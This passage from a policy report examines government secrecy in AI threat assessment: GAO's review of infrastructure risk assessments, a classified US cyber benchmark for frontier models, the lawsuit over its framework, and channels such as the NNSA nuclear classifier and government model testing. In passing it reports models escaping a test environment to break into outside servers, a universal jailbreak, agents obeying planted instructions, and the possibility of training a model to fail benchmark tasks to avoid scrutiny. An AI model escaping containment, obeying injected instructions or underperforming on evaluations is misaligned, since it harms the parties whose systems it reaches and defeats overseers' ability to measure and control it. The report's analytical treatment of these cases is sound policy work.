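| Matching those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies described the uses of AI and possible safeguards for it well, but they assessed the risks poorly. Most identified threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts, but only one gave the likelihood that a threat would exploit a vulnerability. None measured both likelihood and magnitude, which GAO requires to determine a level of risk.

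Ranking risks by expected loss requires estimates of both likelihood and damage. A hypothetical water company might face a 30% chance each year that someone uses AI-written emails to steal $200,000, and a 0.1% chance that someone tampers with the AI system that controls water treatment and causes $500 million of damage. The expected losses are $60,000 and $500,000 a year, so the company should deal with the treatment system first. If the chance of tampering is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the emails come first. The company can't tell which to address first from an assessment that describes both dangers vividly but gives no likelihoods. GAO similarly noted that agencies had failed to match protective measures to risks partly because they hadn't evaluated the risks.

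The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and the lack of data on its uses and risks. GAO also blamed DHS because its template hadn't asked agencies to estimate likelihood, assign a level of risk or match protective measures to risks. Lack of contact with industry is a less convincing excuse, since 17 of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questionnaire said agencies had asked for their views.

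Government readers of these 17 documents would have found more about particular systems and weaknesses than the public guidelines contained, but hardly any probabilities and no combined measure of risk. The common assumption that a government's unpublished assessments contain the estimates missing from its public ones was therefore mostly wrong here. The estimates were missing because the agencies hadn't made them, not because anyone had removed them to protect a source or contain a hazard.

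The result doesn't carry over directly to intelligence assessments. GAO cited the "potential sensitivity" of the 17 documents as its reason for not naming the sectors behind its findings, but it didn't describe the documents as classified. Civilian departments wrote most of them in three months, and much of the content was about failures of infrastructure operators' own AI systems rather than attackers' use of AI. Analysts with intercepts, or weapons scientists at the Energy Department with test results, could produce much better assessments. GAO also checked whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate, so a single well-supported account of a vulnerability could be more useful to a defender than a guessed percentage.

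The agencies' reasons for leaving out likelihoods also apply to classified assessments. Few people had yet attacked infrastructure with AI, so even analysts with security clearances would have few cases on which to base an estimate.

DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to update its guidance and promised to do so by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks after Trump rescinded the order that required them. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS had pushed the expected completion date back to 31 March 2027 because the government had paused its wider infrastructure protection policy for a review.

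## The classified US benchmark for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The benchmark was therefore secret from the start, whereas in the British and Homeland Security cases officials decided what to make public only after analysts had written their assessments.

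A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring the results. If a model's cyber capabilities pass a threshold on the classified benchmark, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give officials early access to it. Even if the government published the whole benchmark, a developer would learn which steps of an attack a model can carry out, but not who is likely to attack, what they can already do without AI, or how probable an attack is. The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons.

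### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to build the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (the president's coordinator for cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

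The Director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as covered, after consulting several of the same officials. The NSA presumably also decides whether a particular model has crossed it, but this is less clear because developers simply "engage the Federal Government" on that question.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a preview before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage lasts, so a company that takes part fully could wait much longer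 than 30 days to sell its model to the public.

Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for AI models, so a developer can legally decline. Ten days after Trump signed the order, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over the framework by the non-profit Protect Democracy. The department used export-control powers, not the June order, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. After what happened to Anthropic, a large American company might reasonably doubt that it could decline without consequences.

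The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a voluntary system will miss models if major developers stay out or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. Both concerns can be right, because the pressure to take part works best on companies that sell to the US government or depend on its goodwill and has little effect on foreign developers.

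### What developers may learn from the test

The order directs the agencies to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't define "appropriate", set a deadline or name the official who decides. "Such assessments" most naturally means the results of testing models, which wouldn't include the tasks or the threshold. The Next Web read the clause more broadly, reporting that the government would share the threshold with developers as appropriate.

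How well companies can respond to being covered depends heavily on what the agencies choose to share. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and covers any model that solves at least 60. One company's model can solve 57% of tasks of this kind, but because the benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks, the model has about a 30% chance of being covered. A second company's model can solve 95% and will almost certainly be covered. If officials tell both companies only that their models are covered, the first may spend heavily on safeguards it barely needs, and the second may not realise how capable its model is.

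The scores would let the companies tell these situations apart. A breakdown by stage of attack would be even more useful, because a model that finds software flaws but struggles to navigate a network needs different safeguards from one with the opposite strengths. But the more detail officials share, the more they reveal about what the NSA tests and considers dangerous. Sharing any of these three versions would comply with the order.

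A developer could also estimate the threshold from repeated yes-or-no answers. If one of its models solves 40% of its own hacking tests and is not covered, and a later model solves 55% and is covered, the threshold probably corresponds to a score between the two. Further models would narrow the range. This is the mosaic effect again, and it favours companies that release many advanced models over a newcomer with one.

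### Four layers with different rules

People often refer to the whole system as classified, but it has four layers, and the reasons for silence differ between them.

| Layer | What it contains | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | Who does what, the deadlines, the limits on government power | Public | Everyone |
| The framework | How companies take part | Officials called it unclassified in August 2026 but didn't publish it; in October the government claimed a national security exemption | The government and participating companies |
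| The benchmark and threshold | The tasks, the scoring and the line for coverage | Classified | Officials with clearance and a need to know |
| The results | What each model could do, and whether it was covered | No duty to publish | The government, and developers "as appropriate" |

Classification explains why the government hasn't disclosed the benchmark, the threshold, or any results that would reveal them. It doesn't explain why the government hasn't named the participating companies or said how many models it has reviewed. Nor does it explain officials' silence about the framework in August, when one told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. Officials chose not to publish it, and they needed no legal reason for that until someone filed a freedom of information request.

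The government's silence is only part of the reason the public knows so little about the results, because companies can keep quiet as well. A developer whose model did badly has an obvious reason not to mention the result, and one whose model was covered may not want customers to think of it as a hacking tool.

### What is known of its use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework and, according to Campus Technology, which relays reporting by Politico, asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests without government interference. The White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. The request makes sense for companies that adjust their models constantly, but it leaves open how many changes a developer can make, and how many users can see them, before the government needs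 to look at the model again. The framework may specify this.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only participating companies would learn the details.

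The framework reportedly covers proprietary models with the strongest cyber capabilities and excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials could test an open model before its release, but they can't usefully restrict it afterward. If CyberScoop was right in June that open models trailed the leading ones by six to eight months, an ability that brings a proprietary model under review could appear within a year in an open model that the framework doesn't cover.

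The best-known submission is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He gave no score and didn't say whether the government had designated Astra as covered. He also mentioned engaging with "safety institutes" in the US, the UK and elsewhere, which are separate from the NSA. His comments show that the government reviewed Astra, but not that anyone ran it through the classified benchmark or that OpenAI learned anything from the results.

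The order also affected public reporting on AI tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish some of its reviews of AI models. In June, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo, administration officials told it to pause public reports while agencies implemented the order. It had not resumed publication by November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre, by then renamed, as having no permanent leader. The new system does not require anyone to replace this public source of test results.

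### The case for a secret test

The most common argument for classifying the benchmark is that hostile states and criminals could use its detailed hacking tasks to measure and improve their own AI systems. The tasks could also show which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and any based on real software weaknesses would have to stay secret until those weaknesses were fixed. Campus Technology accepts that the risk of helping adversaries improve their systems may make some secrecy unavoidable.

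A published test would also be easy to game. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, which training on the answers can inflate. With this benchmark, a developer might want a low score, because a covered model faces more scrutiny and perhaps a delayed launch. In the invented example with 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, a developer whose model solves 70 could train it to fail 15 of them. The model would then score 55 and avoid coverage, but it would still solve about 70% of similar tasks that weren't on the list. No company is known to have done this, but a testing agency should still guard against it.

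Classifying the tasks may not be enough to keep them from developers. If officials send the tasks to a model running on a company's own computers, the company can read them in its records. To prevent that, the agencies would need a copy of the model on a government system, which asks much more of a company whose most valuable property is the model. The order requires protections for the developer's intellectual property and confidentiality but doesn't specify where the tests take place.

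These arguments are strong for the tasks and weaker for everything else. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many days officials have to reply to a developer, or whether a company can appeal a designation. The threshold falls in between. A score of "60 out of 100" is useless to an attacker who doesn't know the tasks. Describing in words the level that worries the NSA could reveal more, though AI companies already publish such descriptions in their own frameworks.

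A Semafor column on the framework gave a different explanation, arguing that the government isn't hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compared AI to aviation in the 1920s, when safe practice was still decades away, and said that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do. Officials would keep those findings private anyway, because they could use them for hacking as well as defence.

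Some evidence suggests that the classified material has little substance. The framework is seven pages long, according to the government's index of records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The 60-day deadline was also shorter than the 90 days agencies had for the 2024 infrastructure assessments, in which GAO found hardly any estimates of likelihood. But short procedural documents are normal, and the framework's length is not evidence about the benchmark. The NSA also had earlier work to build on, since US intelligence agencies had already tested Mythos by June. The benchmark may well be good even if the framework is thin.

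### The objections

Critics from different political traditions have objected to the secrecy for different reasons. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that keeping the testing regime secret violates the rule of law and risks making the regime as prescriptive as licensing. Cato is concerned about the government's power over companies. If a company can't read the rules, it can't easily show that officials have broken them, and it may do whatever officials ask to be safe. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so it offers little help in such a dispute.

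Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, is more concerned with public accountability. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but says it has "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release. Its representative Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, which the government could explain without revealing anything about hacking or intelligence.

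Classification also raises a question of fairness between companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company can't plan its launch date around a review if it doesn't know whether its model is likely to qualify. Large companies have an advantage even if they didn't ask for one, because they know the procedure, already have contacts in the agencies, and employ security teams that can handle a classified process.

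Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to administration officials on 3 August, the day the White House said the framework was complete. In the letter, which Schiff's office released as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked for the process and standards for deciding that a model is a national security risk. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". According to Campus Technology, they also asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal or correct a problem. They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

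The senators' request was a sensible way to test whether the secrecy was justified, because an administration that was only protecting the benchmark could have answered most of these questions in public and put the rest in the annex. The deadline passed in early September, and the framework was still unpublished.

All of these critics could get what they are asking for without seeing the hacking tasks. The disagreement is mostly about the rules around the test, and I think the case for keeping those rules secret is weak, though a few sentences of the framework may well deserve protection.

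### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, which says it works to prevent American democracy from declining into authoritarianism, filed freedom of information requests for the framework on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four government bodies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group wants the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for deciding who gets early access to models. Its complaint expressly leaves out the benchmark and the threshold.

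It argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because each new model gives the government another chance to apply rules that nobody outside can read. It also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Outside researchers could then study how the safeguards had failed, but they couldn't find out whether the government's framework tests for such behaviour. A benchmark of hacking skill might not distinguish models that hack unasked from equally skilled models that don't.

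The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. OpenAI was explaining an incident that was already public and was its own fault, while the NSA would be describing a test it intends to use again. But the comparison still shows that people can publish a good deal about dangerous AI behaviour soon after they discover it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page. It supplied an index describing each record and naming the legal exemption claimed for it.

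| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information; internal or privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal or privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

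The first entry is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national security exemption protects classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage". The official may have spoken imprecisely, or only part of the document may be classified. Officials may also have classified it later, which Executive Order 13526 allows under stricter conditions even after someone has requested a document. If the text was already classified on 4 August, either everyone who read it at the meeting with companies should have had clearance, or officials must have shown them another version.

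Freedom of information law normally requires agencies to release any part of a partly classified document that they can reasonably separate from the rest. The government says none of the framework's 60 pages contains such a part. That is surprising for a framework that was supposed to tell private companies how to cooperate, though it may be right for a list of names.

The claim about internal communications is also doubtful. The exemption for them mainly protects advice that officials exchange before a decision, but officials had described the framework as complete and discussed it with outsiders. The exemption also covers some presidential communications, and the government may be relying on that.

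The 28 messages identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies gave the National Cyber Director. This reason is mainly commercial and has little to do with intelligence sources or dangerous knowledge. A company could reasonably object to its rivals reading its customer list.

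The index shows that officials were clearing partners from 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. The earliest messages probably concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was then available only to partners designated by the government. The index doesn't show how many models or partners the messages cover, or whether the NSA had set its threshold by June. The public knows the dates of the messages only because of the lawsuit.

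The legal basis for the arrangement is still unknown. In response to that part of the request, the government pointed to the May draft order. It is withholding the order on grounds of privilege, not national security, because the draft includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and government lawyers. Protect Democracy also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws, but the index lists no record of them.

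The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny reported the refusal in November and found no court ruling on the government's grounds. No ruling or release had come to light by early December.

### Changes by December 2026

The administration has added new arrangements without replacing the June order. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the companies agreed to monitor their models in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to accept audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers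 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

The Accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the benchmark doesn't. But the auditors will check the companies' own controls, so developers won't learn from the audits where the NSA sets its threshold or whether their next models will be covered.

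Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who implemented the order, has also left. In November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Her office is a defendant in the lawsuit and holds the trusted-partner lists, so she could reconsider the refusal, but she had announced no change by early December.

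Congress may apply more pressure in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies and the administration. A committee could subpoena the framework, and members could see the benchmark in a closed session, but neither step would give the public or small developers access to the documents.

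The reported provisions of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill on AI safety, concern what companies must disclose, and none would oblige the NSA to explain its threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting as the areas in which the bill would limit new state rules for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it in November to let stricter state laws stand and to expand incident reporting.

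## How developers learn more than the public does

AI companies can learn some of what governments leave out of public documents. A company can get staff cleared to read secret material, send executives to a briefing, receive a sanitised list of warning signs, let government experts test its models, or exchange findings with other companies.

| Channel | What the company puts in | What it gets back | Who may see it |
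|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Employees who pass vetting, and usually an approved building | Secret reports that bear on their work | Those employees, if they need the information |
| One-off briefing | A few senior people for an hour or a day | A spoken account of a threat | The people in the room |
| Sanitised indicators | A practical use for them, such as a filter | Signs of misuse, with few or no reasons | Staff whom the agency agrees to |
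| Government testing | Access to a model, often before release | Weaknesses and sometimes scores for that model | The developer and the testers |
| Industry sharing | Its own findings | Other companies' findings | Member companies |

### Cleared staff and cleared buildings

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. A company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for clearance, normally because a contract requires access to classified information. Officials then check whether foreign owners could influence the company, and its key managers must get clearances. After that, the company can put forward other staff, and investigators examine their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts, often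 for months. The most sensitive intelligence must stay in specially built rooms where phones are banned.

These rules favour companies that sell to the government. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to agree to work on classified US military networks, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a sales contract doesn't entitle a company's staff to read threat assessments. An engineer cleared to install a model on a military network doesn't, in the legal sense, need to know what intelligence agencies think about terrorists and nerve agents.

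Cleared employees also can't share classified findings with their uncleared colleagues. Suppose a company's one cleared safety researcher reads that a violent group has been using chatbots to get past a particular stage in making a toxin. If she asks her colleagues to write a test for that stage, she reveals the secret. She can ask the agency for a tearline, the shareable version of a report, and wait. She can also check whether the company's existing tests cover the stage, but if they don't, she can't explain why she is worried.

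Nationality is another obstacle. The US gives full clearances only to its own citizens. Officials can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access up to the Secret level, but not to Top Secret material or to Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. AI companies recruit worldwide, so the person best able to design a test may not be allowed to learn what it should cover.

Companies can get some of the benefit by hiring former officials. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council that includes former senators and former leaders from the Defense, Energy and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies (Anthropic, 2025). Former officials must keep the secrets they learned in office, but they know which agency to ask and can often tell when an official statement is unusually strong.

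### One-off briefings

Agencies can brief people who don't normally have access to secrets. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to ineligible people if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Agencies can also grant temporary clearances. Reuters reported in May 2013 that the FBI had given them to scores of American bank executives after repeated attacks on online banking. The executives joined a secure video conference from FBI offices around the country about who was behind the attacks.

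A briefing is quick and doesn't require a contract. It can tell an executive who might attack and how likely an attack is, which helps in deciding how much to spend on defence. It is much less useful for designing a test, because the listeners usually can't take notes away, go back to the analysts with the engineers' questions or explain to the engineers why their priorities have changed. They may also forget the analysts' caveats. Companies can say very little about these briefings afterwards, so outsiders don't know how often AI developers receive them.

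### The nuclear indicators

The fullest public account of a restricted channel concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

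The experts needed a secure system because both their questions and the answers were sensitive. If a weapons designer asked an ordinary chatbot how to solve a certain engineering problem, anyone with access to the records would learn that the problem mattered.

Anthropic described the next stages in August 2025:

1. NNSA staff tried for a year to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models.
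2. They used what they had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.
4. Starting from the NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels.
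5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts protected both the NNSA, which could not share classified material, and Anthropic, which did not want to share its users' conversations.

Anthropic's test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since the only errors were missed weapons prompts, 5.2% of the weapons prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts. Weapons prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test, or about 220 out of 300, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. Only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80.

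Because weapons-related conversations are rare in real use, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its error rate is low. Suppose users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects, 100 of them are worrying, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the worrying conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A company would need a further check before acting on a flag.

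Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, where it flagged some conversations about recent events in the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. This was a useful unplanned test, but the red team was deliberately asking alarming questions, which a careful weapon maker would avoid. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic.

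The test measured how well the classifier had learned the NNSA's list. Only people with access to the secrets can judge whether the list covers the routes to a weapon that matter most. As Anthropic describes it, the list also contains only part of a threat model. It includes some information about the harm and the steps on which a weapon maker might want help, but nothing about who is likely to try, how far they could get without Claude, or how much difference Claude would make. A company can block dangerous conversations without this information, but it can't decide from the list whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

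### What Anthropic publishes about nuclear risk

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, said that Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on the NNSA. It added that the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and that the company did not publish the results.

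In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Since then, the company's weapons thresholds have covered only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is for help with known weapons, and CB-2 is for help with new ones. For these thresholds, the July card for Opus 5 reports only biological evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, applies the same two thresholds. The thresholds don't show whether the NNSA tested these models.

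The amount of detail on chemical and biological weapons is very different. In the card for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes the CB-1 actor as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Outside and internal experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the company's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

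From this, an outsider can work out the actor, much of the step, a rough baseline, the size of the uplift and that the experts disagreed. Anthropic published all of it without giving a recipe. The hazard of nuclear information might justify leaving out the tasks, but a rating on the same five-point scale would reveal far less. The difference in disclosure probably has more to do with the law on Restricted Data and with the NNSA, rather than Anthropic, holding the detailed results.

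### Private feedback from government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for most of the leading developers. A company gives the testers access to a model, often before release and sometimes with reduced safeguards. The testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, then report to the company, which can fix the problems before anyone else hears of them. In November 2026, for example, AISI was among three outside groups that had tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

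The private reports describe specific weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the model could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also received more than a dozen reports from AISI on its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that month that it had given both institutes early versions of its safeguards. Their testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden requests, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system in response. The public learned about these weaknesses from the companies, in general terms, after the companies had fixed them.

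The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from more than 30 systems the institute had studied since November 2023. The institute wrote that it did not intend to compare particular models or developers, and it withheld the details of high-risk tasks. It reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A developer would want to know whether its own model was the weaker one and which attacks had succeeded.

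Pooled results can still be very informative. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the odds ratio would imply about 34% in the other group. This result gives a baseline and a size of uplift, both missing from the British government's Annex B in 2023. It covers only the writing, though, and a novice with a good protocol may still fail in the laboratory.

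AISI also publishes some results for individual models. In April 2026 it reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of its simulated networks, an exercise in which a model must carry out an attack in many stages. The developer may also learn where in the network its model struggled, which is more useful to it than the overall result.

In the US, CAISI's public reports have differed from its private work. Its most prominent report of 2025 covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. The American companies could discuss their own models' weaknesses with CAISI in private. Outsiders have had even less information since June 2026, when officials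 told the centre to pause its public reports.

What a company learns from tests on classified systems is much harder to establish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, the official who described the Mythos exercise to the Associated Press said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had carried it out through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. Real government networks are a better test than practice ones, but the details that would make the result useful to a developer, such as which defences stopped the model, are also the ones a foreign spy would want. Classified testing also needs suitable computers. In June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud system for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon (NNSA, 2026). It presented the system as part of its own modernisation, though it could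 presumably host models as well.

### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum's six members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to advanced AI. The Forum's director described the agreement to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum publishes general guidance on its website and shares the rest through a private channel. If Google found a jailbreak that might work on other companies' models, it could tell Anthropic and Meta without revealing it to potential attackers.

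Nobody needs a security clearance to take part in the Forum's channel, so it avoids most of the problems with secret reports. But it combines only what the companies know, which is part of the threat model. A developer can see that an account asked for help with malicious software, and can ban the account, without learning who was behind it or whether an attack followed. An intelligence agency may know about the group and the victim without knowing which model helped.

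Meserole told the subcommittee that companies also need clearer guidance on the law. Competition law limits agreements between rivals, and sharing technical findings could look like collusion if it led them to delay products together. Export controls can treat giving certain technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the US. Companies also want to know when the public could obtain information they voluntarily give the government.

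He recommended strengthening existing channels rather than building new ones, because trusted relationships take time to establish. That is sensible for a fast-moving threat, though it also suits the Forum, which runs one of the channels. He also warned that important signals can get lost as the volume of technical information grows, and said companies should share information that others can act on.

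Anthropic promised to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Forum as a blueprint that any developer could follow in partnership with the NNSA. The method is easy to pass on, but a company that wants the NNSA's experts to check its labels still needs the NNSA to agree.

### Unequal access

Most of these channels favour large American companies. The Forum's members are all American. A start-up without a government contract will struggle to find a sponsor for a clearance, and a foreign-owned company faces an extra review of its owners. Government testers have limited time and spend most of it on the most capable models.

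Sharing findings with only some developers is unfair and also leaves gaps in protection. Open models trail proprietary ones by only four to eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute, and developers of open models may never hear a warning that a government gave OpenAI in private. But giving the same details to every developer who asked would be close to publishing them.

Access also depends on relations with the government of the day. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, and President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's models immediately. According to sofokleous10.gr's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI then announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's chief executive said the terms included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the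 use of force, the conditions Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

The break was only partial, for practical reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, relaying the New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff had personally approved continued supply to the NSA. The intelligence agencies didn't have enough of the newest chips to run other companies' latest models, and Mythos could run on older ones. However, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that by late June parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute.

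None of these decisions was based on how much Anthropic needed to know about threats. A company that loses its place on classified networks also loses the contracts that justify its clearances, and its employees can then no longer read secret reports. The nuclear work continued after Trump took office, and Anthropic announced the classifier seven months later, but it is unclear whether the 2026 dispute affected that work.

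## Can a developer build a threat model on evidence it cannot inspect?

Most developers have no cleared staff and no agency that will brief them, so they work from the public text. If that text calls some misuse of AI "likely" without giving grounds, the developer has to decide how far to raise its own estimate of the threat and what to change in its tests. It can reasonably rely on the agency for the estimate if it has some reason to think that the unseen evidence exists and adds to what is already public. But trusting the agency, even when the trust is deserved, doesn't give the developer the facts it needs to design tests.

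### Reasons to trust an expert whose reasons are hidden

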